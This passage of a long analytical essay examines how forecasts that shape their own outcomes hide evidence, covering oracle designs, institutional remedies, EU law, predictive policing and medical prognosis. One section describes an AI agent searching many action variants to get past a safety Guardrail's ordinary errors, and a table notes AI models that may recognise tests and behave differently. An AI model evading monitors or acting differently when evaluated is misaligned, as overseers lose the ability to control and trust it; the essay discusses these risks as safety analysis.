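The process never reaches 80% or 90%, because it starts below the tipping point at 80%. Heitzig also proposes an even-handed rule, which takes the smallest acceptable set containing the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. The two rules give very different reports, and under his formula the chance of success differs after each report.

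| Rule | Reported set | Chance of success after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set | 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40% | 22% |
| Even-handed set | 10% to 90% | 41% |
| No answer | none | 40% |

The oracle chooses nothing under either rule, but the choice of rule nearly doubles or halves the founder's chances, and Heitzig leaves that choice to the designers. Leaving it to them is still an improvement if the danger is a hidden preference inside the system, because the designers have to fix the rule in advance and others can inspect it.

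Heitzig suggests his method as a replacement for the Scaffold's choice between self-consistent forecasts, but the two approaches can conflict. Suppose the chance of a run on the bank in the newspaper example would be 65% if the newspaper published nothing. Under a version of Heitzig's smallest-set rule that reports only intervals, the forecast would be 65% to 90%, because repeated correction from 65% leads up to 90%. The Scaffold's preference for less harm would lead to a forecast of 10%, which is also self-consistent. Heitzig's rule doesn't favour any outcome, even the avoidance of a bank run, which nearly everybody wants.

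The interval version also distinguishes the two lenders whose records looked identical. If a range of forecasts never causes a more extreme reaction than the single forecasts within it, and a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, the interval runs from the baseline to the forecast that repeated correction would reach. That interval is 5% to 10% for the original lender and only 10% for its rival. The width of the interval shows the effect of the pricing, which can't be seen from a single forecast of 10%.

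However, the oracle must already know how borrowers would react to forecasts that the lender never used in order to calculate the interval. Heitzig lists this as an open question, because we can observe only the outcome of the report that the oracle actually makes. An oracle that knows the response function can use his method to choose what to report, but the method does not recover a response function that the opacity loop has hidden.

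### When software acts on the answers

The guarantees weaken in different ways when software acts on the forecasts directly. For the counterfactual oracle, an erasure must also hide the answer from the software, which then needs another basis for its decision. Many organisations would switch to a backup model. That recreates the problem of the second oracle, because the forecasts would describe a world run by the backup. The oracle would still gain nothing by manipulating anyone through answers that earn zero, so the safety argument weakens less than the usefulness of the answers does.

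The low-bandwidth oracle depends on operators who check each result before asking the next question. Suppose a lender's software requests a "yes" or "no" on 20 loan applications before any of the loans has been repaid or has defaulted. Each answer is a single bit, but together they allow about a million combinations, and nobody has checked those for safety.

A set-valued forecast creates a different problem, because software that sets an interest rate needs a single number. If programmers tell the software to use the middle of the reported range, they make the choice that the oracle was supposed to avoid. The outcome will still fall in the reported set, as long as the oracle's model of how people react to the forecast also includes how the software reacts.

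Lu and Bengio describe how the Scientist AI would supervise an agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal. Suppose the agent proposes to install a patch for a software flaw. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other software compares these estimates with fixed thresholds and permits the installation, requests more checks or human approval, or blocks it.

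An agent that searches for ways past the Guardrail weakens the argument that dangerous errors must be coordinated. Suppose the Guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000. If an agent tries 1,000 variants of a harmful action and the errors are independent, at least one variant gets through about 63% of the time. This can happen even if the Predictor has no hidden goal, because the agent's search finds the Predictor's ordinary errors. The bound does not cover this case because Bengio and colleagues exclude agents built on the Predictor.

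Blocking an action can also do harm. The Guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it, on the assumption that withholding is the cautious option. But blocking a patch leaves a known flaw open, and blocking an instruction to a power station may cause a blackout. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis and a safe default action.

The Guardrail's record has the same gap as the records of the two fraud alarms. If the Guardrail wrongly blocks a whole class of useful actions, the next dataset will not show the mistake. Consequence-invariant training removes any reward for such mistakes, but the opacity loop can form even if the Predictor has no motive to create it, as long as people respond to an apparently good record.

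Lu and Bengio therefore treat the Predictor as one safeguard among several. They would also restrict the tools and networks an agent can use, have independent software verify its proposed actions, and monitor it through a one-way channel that reports to people or to a separate control system.

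## The view that institutions must limit what forecasts decide

Many philosophers, lawyers and political theorists who write about prediction see the opacity loop as a problem of authority rather than a fault in the model. A forecast has an effect only when somebody with power over loans, patrols or hospital beds acts on it, and the same organisation often decides who checks the result. A loop formed even when the forecasts were random numbers, as Captain Deployment's were.

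King and Mertens's *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* uses as its main example a school experiment that had no predictive model. In the 1960s, the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the pupils of an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it could identify children who were about to "bloom". They then named about a fifth of the pupils, whom they had picked at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more on the test than their classmates. Psychologists still argue about the size of the effect, but the forecasts contained no information about the children, so any effect came from how the teachers responded.

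### Four elements of a self-fulfilling prophecy

King and Mertens break a self-fulfilling prophecy into four elements:

1. Somebody treats the forecast as credible.
2. Somebody uses it, by acting on it, publishing it or feeding it into another calculation.
3. The outcome, or the way people measure it, is sensitive to that use.
4. The predicted outcome comes about because of that sensitivity.

An institution controls the first two elements and often part of the third, since it may choose how to measure the outcome. Its reasons for believing a forecast may have little to do with evidence. People may rely on a forecast because the forecaster is famous, others rely on it, they like its conclusion, or the procedure calls for one. When the forecast comes true, the original reason seems justified, even if it was a prejudice.

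The fourth element also complicates responsibility. Suppose a teacher expects a pupil to do well and so gives him harder work, and he succeeds because of it. Without the harder work, he might have failed, or he might have found some other motivation and succeeded anyway. King and Mertens count the forecast as self-fulfilling in both cases, just as a careless camper causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one. An experiment that compares success rates with and without the forecast detects only the first kind of case, so it can understate how often the forecast helped cause success.

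King and Mertens trace most self-fulfilling prophecies to what they call a process mistake, in which people treat something as fixed when their own actions influence it. They argue that automation makes this mistake harder to notice, partly because companies separate the people who build a model from the managers who use it. The management article that recommends this separation describes a large industrial company where analysts forecast staff availability from records of holidays and absences. Managers saw only a simple display of the staff they would need and the actions to take. If those actions include overtime that makes people ill, they affect the absences in the next forecast, but neither group can easily see this. Machine learning also makes forecasts without explanations more common.

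Knowing about the feedback is not enough to prevent the loop. When a test predicts a poor outcome for a comatose patient, doctors may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Everyone involved understands that the prediction contributed to the death, and the decision may be right. But none of these patients survives to show that the test was wrong, and if the doctors trust the test more for that reason, they are treating missing evidence as support for it.

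### Forecasts that nobody can test afterwards

*The Prediction Society* (Matsumi and Solove, 2025) argues that the law has trouble with such cases. Privacy laws often let people correct false records about themselves. A borrower can show that a lender has the wrong figure for her income, but she cannot show that a forecast of default is false before the loan falls due. Matsumi and Solove call this the unfalsifiability problem. If the lender refuses the loan, she never gets the chance to repay it, which they call the preemptive intervention problem. They add that forecasts can fulfil themselves and can "fossilize" past inequality by projecting old patterns into the future.

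A reviewer of an earlier draft noted in the law journal Jotwell that Matsumi and Solove first separate prophecy, based on superstition, from forecasting, based on calculation, but that the distinction blurs as their argument proceeds. In an opacity loop, the overseer would also have trouble telling the two apart.

A holdout partly answers this argument, because it can test whether the forecasts for a thousand similar borrowers are right on average. But it can't test the forecast for a borrower whom the lender refused, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid the loan.

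In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then deciding about that person based on the prediction, at least without a special justification. They call this practice predictive optimization. They imagine a US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a forecast of each applicant's accident risk. Teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail don't drive, so there is no driving record that could confirm or refute the forecast.

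Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight important ones, including tools for bail decisions, child protection, hiring and lending. Developers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to those promises:

- An accurate forecast may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because he is moving to another city, and extra tuition will not keep him.
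- The model predicts a stand-in for what people care about, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The data come from a different population. In some places that use one US bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict. A model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending and had access to 137.
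- If two groups have different rates of an outcome, calibrated forecasts generally cannot also give them equal rates of false alarms.
- A meaningful appeals process costs money, which reduces the savings from automation.
- People adapt to the score, for example by opening credit cards they don't need.

Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws come from the method itself, so developers and their customers should have to justify each use before it begins, and they supply 27 questions for that purpose. In the February 2023 draft they called the practice presumptively illegitimate, whereas in the abstract of the 2024 journal version they say that it fails "on its own terms".

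The survey supports shifting the burden of proof better than it supports a general verdict. Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases. However, they counted their own analysis and evidence from related systems as partial evidence, and for one life-insurance tool all seven entries are partial. The survey shows that the objections are worth raising for each system, but not how much harm any system does or whether the alternative would do less.

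This view also overlaps with the statistical one. Perdomo and all four critics later contributed to Liu, Raji and colleagues' *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which deals with the gap between predicting an outcome and intervening to change it.

### When disclosure helps

A common demand is that institutions disclose how their systems work. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for overseeing AI and argues that disclosure solves the problem in some of them but not in others. One of the six, the inspection regime of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), covers nuclear material, but people often propose it as a model for AI. Rost rates each arrangement on six requirements from political theory:

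- legitimacy: the reasons for its decisions are acceptable to the people they bind;
- accountability: somebody can demand explanations and impose penalties;
- corrigibility: somebody outside can correct or stop the system;
- non-domination: the people affected can challenge decisions;
- subsidiarity: authority sits at the lowest level that works;
- resilience: the arrangement survives the failure of one part.

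The possible ratings are strong, adequate, strained and failing.

| Arrangement | Source of the opacity | Is disclosure enough? | Requirements rated strained or failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores in US sentencing | Trade secrets | Yes | 3 of 6 |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | More devices than reviewers can follow | Partly | 1 of 6 |
| EU AI Act | Standards bodies turn values into technical rules | Partly | 3 of 6 |
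| IAEA inspections | AI abilities cannot be counted like centrifuges | No | 2 of 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | AI models may recognise a test and behave differently | No | 4 of 6 |
| AI companies' voluntary safety commitments | The company oversees itself | No | 6 of 6 |

COMPAS, for example, is opaque because it is a trade secret. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if a court or legislature forced the company to disclose how it works. Disclosure is effective here because such a reviewer can use the information, and the tool doesn't behave differently when someone examines it.

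Disclosure fails when a company writes its own standards, runs its own tests and interprets the results, because information cannot replace an overseer with power. Even if the company published everything, readers could not reject the standard or impose a penalty. Rost cites the AI company Anthropic, which revised its safety policy in May 2025. Outside observers said some of the changes weakened the policy, but no outside body could demand that the company justify them.

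The lender is in a similar position if it makes the forecasts, sets the rates, counts the defaults and grades the forecasts. The comparison may also be a problem for Rost's theory, which links self-oversight to highly capable systems. Rost writes that a simple system with this kind of opacity would count against the theory, and any firm that checks its own simple scoring model without outside review seems to be an example.

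The ratings are the judgement of one person, Rost, who also designed the framework and runs an institute concerned with governing advanced AI. Rost acknowledges this and calls the patterns hypotheses. He names three borderline ratings, two of them for the EU AI Act. If those two were reversed, the Act would have five strained requirements, more than the UK institute's four, and the tendency for strain to rise with the capability of the AI would be much less clear. Rost also acknowledges that the most capable systems have the weakest institutions overseeing them, so six cases cannot show whether capability or weak oversight causes the strain. The argument about disclosure is stronger because it doesn't depend on the ratings.

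### Ways to break the loop

One remedy is to give forecasting, acting and evaluating to separate bodies. This interrupts the loop in which a match between forecast and outcome is taken as proof of quality. An evaluator who neither built the model nor profits from it has less reason to accept the match, and can measure the outcome independently. In Captain Deployment's city, the evaluator could ask residents whether they had been victims of crime instead of counting police reports. But separation can also hide the feedback, as it did at the industrial company, and King and Mertens want forecasters and users to coordinate more closely, with somebody responsible for the whole system. Both aims can be met if the evaluator is independent of the other two bodies but sees their work. Even an independent evaluator could not distinguish the original lender from its rival by their records, which are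 identical. To do so, it would need the power to order that some cases go ahead without the forecast.

An institution can also log its forecasts before it acts on them, which prevents people from deciding afterwards what counts as success. Suppose a hospital records that 60 of 100 flagged patients would return without follow-up care and 30 with it, and then gives all 100 the care. If 30 return, the result supports the second figure but doesn't test the first. If 50 return, something in the forecast was wrong, and managers cannot present the 50 who did not return as proof that it was right. If the log had said only "high risk", neither result could have shown the forecast to be wrong. Staff should also record what they did and why.

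The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a related principle to medical devices that change after approval. The manufacturer can specify in advance which changes it may make and what would trigger a new review. Rost considers this the most transferable idea in the comparison. A lender could likewise specify in advance what evidence would justify letting its model make more decisions. That evidence would have to include more than a good accuracy record.

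A right to contest decisions helps in a different way, because when an appeal succeeds, the institution doesn't act on the forecast and the case becomes a small piece of independent evidence. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants with a forecast default risk of 30%, 50 of them win on appeal, and 5 of those 50 (10%) default. The forecast may have been too high, or the appeal panel may have picked out the safer applicants. The lender has more evidence than it had before, though it is weaker than the evidence a random holdout would give.

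Appeals also protect people from errors directly. Wang and colleagues point to the Netherlands, where the use of a fraud-detection algorithm led to false accusations against 30,000 parents. Many were accused on the basis of incorrect data and had no effective way to object. The scandal brought down the government. For an appeal to work, people need an explanation, access to their data and someone who can change the decision. In the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala doubts that this is practical for systems that make millions of decisions a day, and calls for oversight of the process as well as of individual results.

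Some explanations can even strengthen the loop. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk discusses explanations that tell people what to change to get a better decision. A child-protection system might tell parents to move house or seek mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. The parents have little choice but to comply, even if the advice makes no sense to them. Pamuk argues that compliance reinforces the algorithm's patterns and improves its accuracy, which makes the system harder to reform. She proposes that officials instead justify the whole system, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, to the public by standards that people have set politically.

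An outside audit gives the evidence to someone who doesn't depend on the system's success. The health technology company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops the condition higher than a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. An outside study in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63, and after further press reports Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version, as Wang and colleagues recount. The study could work from records because it tested a claim about those records. An auditor looking for an opacity loop needs stronger powers, such as access to the log and the right to demand an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute lacks such powers. Rost notes that it can test a company's models only if the company agrees, and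 that it cannot block a release.

Authority could also expire unless somebody renews it. In a loop, a system gains decisions one at a time and rarely loses any. With an expiry date, managers would have to make a new case for each decision they wanted to keep delegating. This would apply Wang and colleagues' burden of proof repeatedly instead of only at the start. A lapse could also help show how the system affects outcomes. If the system's pricing authority expired and the lender returned to a flat rate, defaults would fall from 10% to 5%. An improving economy could produce the same fall, so letting the authority lapse in different branches at different times would give better evidence. Expiry achieves little if the renewal board looks only at the accuracy record, or if the institution can no longer function without the system.

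The strongest limit is a ban, which prevents the forecast from affecting the outcome. A ban requires some other way to decide, and Wang and colleagues suggest simple published categories or a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. Unlike categories, a lottery lets a college test its forecasts on students they did not select, if it records the predicted grades of qualified applicants admitted by lot without using those predictions. Courts and legislatures can also restrict a forecast's weight without banning it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores but not treat them as decisive, and required written warnings about the scores' limits. Whether people actually limit the weight they give such advice is a separate empirical question.

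### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains versions of several of these remedies, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the duties for "high-risk" systems, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

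| Provision | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d) | No prediction of a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14 | People must be able to oversee, overrule and stop a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 15 | Developers must limit feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning | December 2027 or August 2028 |

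The ban in Article 5 is in force. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not suspend it, and the European Commission (2025) states that the Act's bans cover systems regardless of when they were released. But the Article 5 ban covers only risk assessments of individual people, so it would not reach Captain Deployment's forecasts of crime hotspots. It also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

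Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to keep people from deferring too readily to high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. This protects people's ability to disagree with an output, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether disagreeing would have been right.

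Article 15 mentions feedback loops by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This duty covers only systems that continue to learn after release, so it would not apply if a police force used a fixed model and trusted it more each year. The same article requires developers to declare a system's accuracy, and the lender could truthfully declare that its forecasts of 10% match its defaults. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify other legal problems with the article.

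*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act, explains that public bodies, and organisations that score people for credit or insurance, will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment is the right time to plan a comparison, but the Act doesn't require one.

The AI Act does not require evidence of what would have happened without the system, even in its postponed provisions. The EU's data protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions, but it doesn't require such evidence either. The FDA comes closer because it requires manufacturers to show that a device is safe and effective. For a device that produces forecasts, though, they can often show this through its accuracy on past cases, without comparing patients whose doctors saw the forecast with patients whose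 doctors did not. Developers may run that comparison voluntarily, and a regulator may ask for it in a particular case, but none of these laws makes it a general condition of using forecasts to make decisions about people.

### The cost of refusing a forecast

Defenders of prediction reply that limits also harm people. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will die without extra care, the hospital can give that care to only 100 patients, and the care saves half of those who need it. If the hospital draws lots, it reaches about 10 of the patients who need the care and saves about 5. If it uses a forecast that places 60 of them among its 100 highest-risk patients, it saves 30. If the hospital had to draw lots until the forecast's developer answered 27 questions, about 25 more of every 1,000 patients would die in the meantime.

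Wang and colleagues set out the published arguments for limiting what forecasts decide. Johnson and Zhang argue that the categories governments use instead of forecasts, such as income below a fixed line, are crude, rarely tested and open to lobbying. Human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many decisions need only a good forecast, and compare them to taking an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain and so creates no feedback.

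Wang and colleagues answer that they found no case of this kind among the systems they studied. In the hospital example, if the patients at highest risk are mostly beyond help and the care saves only one in twelve of them, using the forecast to allocate care saves 5 people, the same as the lottery, even though the forecast is just as accurate. The defenders' estimate of lives lost therefore depends on the effect of acting on the forecast, which an opacity loop hides.

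But decisions made without machine learning can create the same loop. Merton's trade unionists excluded Black workers and then cited the results. A bank that uses a published rule to refuse loans to a whole district can also impoverish the district and take its poverty as confirmation. Wang and colleagues note that simple formulas can often match machine learning and are easier to inspect, but borrowers would respond to a simple formula's prices in the same way. Limits that apply only to machine learning would not address these loops.

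Both sides can accept stricter limits where mistakes do more damage. Wang and colleagues see little harm in a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and sends them advertisements. They ask for much more justification when a public body imposes a burden, such as detention, on someone who cannot go elsewhere. The harm from waiting also depends on how an institution introduces the system. A hospital group can rarely install new software in every ward on the same day. If it draws lots to decide which wards go first, the wards still waiting serve as a comparison group, and no patient waits longer than they would have during any gradual installation.

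## Whether deployed systems show the loop

The four views disagree about remedies, but each assumes that real forecasting systems can create an opacity loop. Testing that assumption means asking four questions about a system:

1. Did acting on the forecast change the outcome?
2. Did the changed outcome enter the record that people use to judge or retrain the system?
3. Did that record lead people to give the system more authority?
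4. Did overseers lose the means of checking the forecasts independently?

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. For example, a hospital's forecasts might change what happens to patients while the hospital uses a holdout group to keep the evidence intact.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 27 papers and sorted feedback loops by what a decision changes: who appears in the data, the people themselves, their measured features, the outcome, or the data that train the next model. In one of their examples, speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it. The developers then receive recordings mainly from native speakers, which makes the problem harder to see. Pagan and colleagues also found that feedback can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it, so finding feedback in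 a system does not show that the feedback is harmful.

### Patrols that return to the same district

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they come across, and those records feed the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this process with an urn that holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day goes as follows:

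1. The police draw a ball at random and send their only patrol to the district of that colour.
2. They put the ball back.
3. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the patrol goes to A tomorrow. A district without a patrol adds no balls to the urn, however much crime it has.

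If the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. There is a one in five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. A longer starting record makes such extremes less likely, but the final split still depends on that record and on luck.

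In the urn model, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol, however small the difference in crime rates. In Ensign and colleagues' example, a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. B would get 52% of patrols if they were allocated in proportion to crime, but in the long run it gets all of them.

However, the long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear. With rates this close, if the two districts start level, B's record has to grow about 2,000-fold before B gets twice as many patrols as A. With one patrol a day and a starting record of 100 crimes in each district, that would typically take over 5,000 years. It happens much faster when crime rates differ more and patrols find several crimes a day.

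Residents also report crimes, wherever police are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the feedback without removing it. In the 10% and 11% example, if reports and patrol discoveries count equally and residents report crime at the true rates, their formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols instead of 52.4%. The reports therefore reduce the runaway result to an error of about one percentage point.

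"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes a correction for crimes that patrols discover. In its model, the police choose where to patrol by drawing a ball from an urn, where each colour stands for a district, and add a ball of that colour when they find a crime. Under the correction, they first draw a second ball and add the new one only if the second has the other colour. Suppose patrols go to district A 90% of the time and district B 10%, and find a crime on 10% of days in either district. In 1,000 days, they find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps a tenth of A's records and nine tenths of B's, which leaves about nine from each. The police can filter the data this way without changing the forecasting software, but they must record whether a patrol discovered each crime or a resident reported it, because reported crimes don't need the correction.

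Ensign and colleagues tested this in a simulation of Oakland, California, using data from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The table gives the recorded past incidents in three districts and the earlier study's estimates of daily drug use from health surveys.

| District | Recorded incidents | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most recorded incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
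| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

When they paired the first district with either of the others and used only patrol discoveries, the urn eventually sent every patrol to the first. That district should have received 57% or 61% of patrols, depending on the pairing, to match its share of estimated drug use. They then ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program. Its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right proportions. With the correction, both the urn and PredPol came close to those proportions, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

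Lum and Isaac simulated what would happen if Oakland used PredPol's program, so their results show what its method could do with such data, not what happened in the city. The table does show a real disparity, with 87 times as many recorded incidents in the first district as in the third but only about 1.6 times the estimated drug use. Crime records can therefore differ greatly from actual behaviour before any forecasting software is involved, and software trained on them would inherit the gap.

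The urn model doesn't address the third question either, because its police follow every draw from the first day, so their trust cannot grow. Field evidence would have to come from a police force that acts on forecasts and records the crimes its patrols discover separately from those residents report. If discovered crime rose in the districts with more patrols while residents' reports and victim surveys stayed flat, the forecasts would be changing the record more than they were tracking crime. PredPol's developers published randomised field trials in 2015, but short trials of whether patrols reduce crime can't settle a question about records accumulated over years.

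### Prognoses that decide treatment

Doctors already act on forecasts in ways that could fulfil them. In small-cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores to avoid aggressive treatment of patients who are expected to do badly anyway. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how a practice like this could harm patients while the model appears to work well.

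Their main case is hypothetical. A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with good forecasts, assuming that the side effects are justifiable for those who will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

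The following invented figures, with 100 patients in each group, show the effect on the model's record. The AUC here measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who died, with ties counted as half.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

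Without radiotherapy, twenty more patients die within six months. The model's AUC also rises, because radiotherapy had been narrowing the gap between the two groups and they are now easier to tell apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume a hospital used to treat everyone or no one, the model sorts patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never reduces survival and the hospital reserves it for patients with good forecasts, the AUC cannot fall. A rise means the model did harm if the hospital used to treat everyone, but good if it used to treat no one. An overseer therefore cannot interpret the change without knowing what doctors did before they had the model.

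In numerical experiments, some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment was beneficial on average. The experiments covered a range of plausible effects rather than real patients, so they show that the problem can occur without extreme conditions, but not how common it is.

A calibration check would catch the harm in the cancer example, because the model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the figure from the old records, but only 20% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated on past data and stays calibrated once doctors act on it, the doctors have either not changed their treatment or changed it only where it makes no difference to the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

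"Useless" is too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. If the centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

The theorem also applies only to a model that nobody retrains. If the centre retrained its model on the new records, the forecast for fast-growing tumours would drop to 20%, and calibration would be perfect again. The lender's forecast of 10% is calibrated for the same reason. Retraining removes the miscalibration that would reveal the harm, but the harm continues. This fits Perdomo's result that calibration can coexist with a bad equilibrium.

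The best evidence from hospitals concerns doctors' own forecasts. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (2026), a review of research on severe brain injury, found that doctors often withdraw life support within days of admission, although they acknowledge that early prognosis is uncertain. In one study it cites, 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later. The review also describes patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal so that organs could be donated. These delays worked like accidental holdouts, because doctors postponed acting on the forecast for a reason unrelated to the patient's chances. The delayed cases show that some fatal forecasts were wrong and would have come true if doctors had acted on them at once, but they are too few and unusual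 to show how often this happens.

Acting on a forecast can also remove the evidence needed to check it, even when doing so doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes forecasts that change what happens from those that change only how it happens, as when doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway. The death still cannot confirm the prognosis, so the answer to the fourth question can be yes even if the answer to the first is no.

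The loss of evidence matters more as medicine improves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%, which excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Better ECMO technology might later raise their chances, but without treated patients from this group, the hospital might not notice that a forecast that was correct when it adopted the rule had become outdated.

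*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests that a learning system should give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. This resembles the correction for patrols, which can give more weight to the crimes police still find in districts they rarely patrol. But if doctors withdraw treatment from every patient with a certain forecast, there are no uninfluenced outcomes among them to count.

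The evidence on how models gain authority is more direct. Van Amsterdam and colleagues report that hospitals generally add prognostic models to their treatment protocols because the models were accurate in validation studies, and that several guidelines and reviews treat such accuracy as sufficient. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, they add that US and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring these models also centres on predictive performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving randomly chosen doctors access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Models thus do enter medical decisions because of their accuracy, at least at the start. The guidelines do not settle whether a good record after deployment then leads to their use in further decisions.

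### A tool that forecasts length of stay

nH Predict is a program that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a company that reviews such care for insurers, began using it for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019. These are private plans that provide US public health insurance, mostly to older people. If the insurer stopped paying on the forecast date, many patients would have to leave, and the forecast would come true. A lawsuit filed in November 2023 by the estate of Gene Lokken and other patients alleges that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to refuse coverage.

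The company denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who can approve care but not refuse it. When a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, who applies Medicare's criteria and does not rely on nH Predict.

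Even on this account, the forecast could affect how long a patient stays. Coordinators use it to plan the patient's return home, for instance by ordering equipment and arranging care. If everything is ready on day 20, the patient can leave that day, which may be what the patient wants. Coordinators also use the forecast to help decide when to review whether care is still necessary. If reviews follow the forecasts, a patient with a 14-day forecast could lose coverage six days before anyone reviews the case of a patient with the same needs and a 20-day forecast. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement, so how closely reviews follow the forecasts is a factual question.

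A more serious allegation is that managers held staff to the forecasts. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the goal presumably applied to averages across many patients. If staff worked to such a goal, a close match between forecasts and stays would reflect their compliance as well as the program's predictive ability, and an analyst who had only the dates could not separate the two.

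No court has yet decided whether this happened. *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors. The company must also produce records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. The court expressly deferred the question of whether the program determines coverage.

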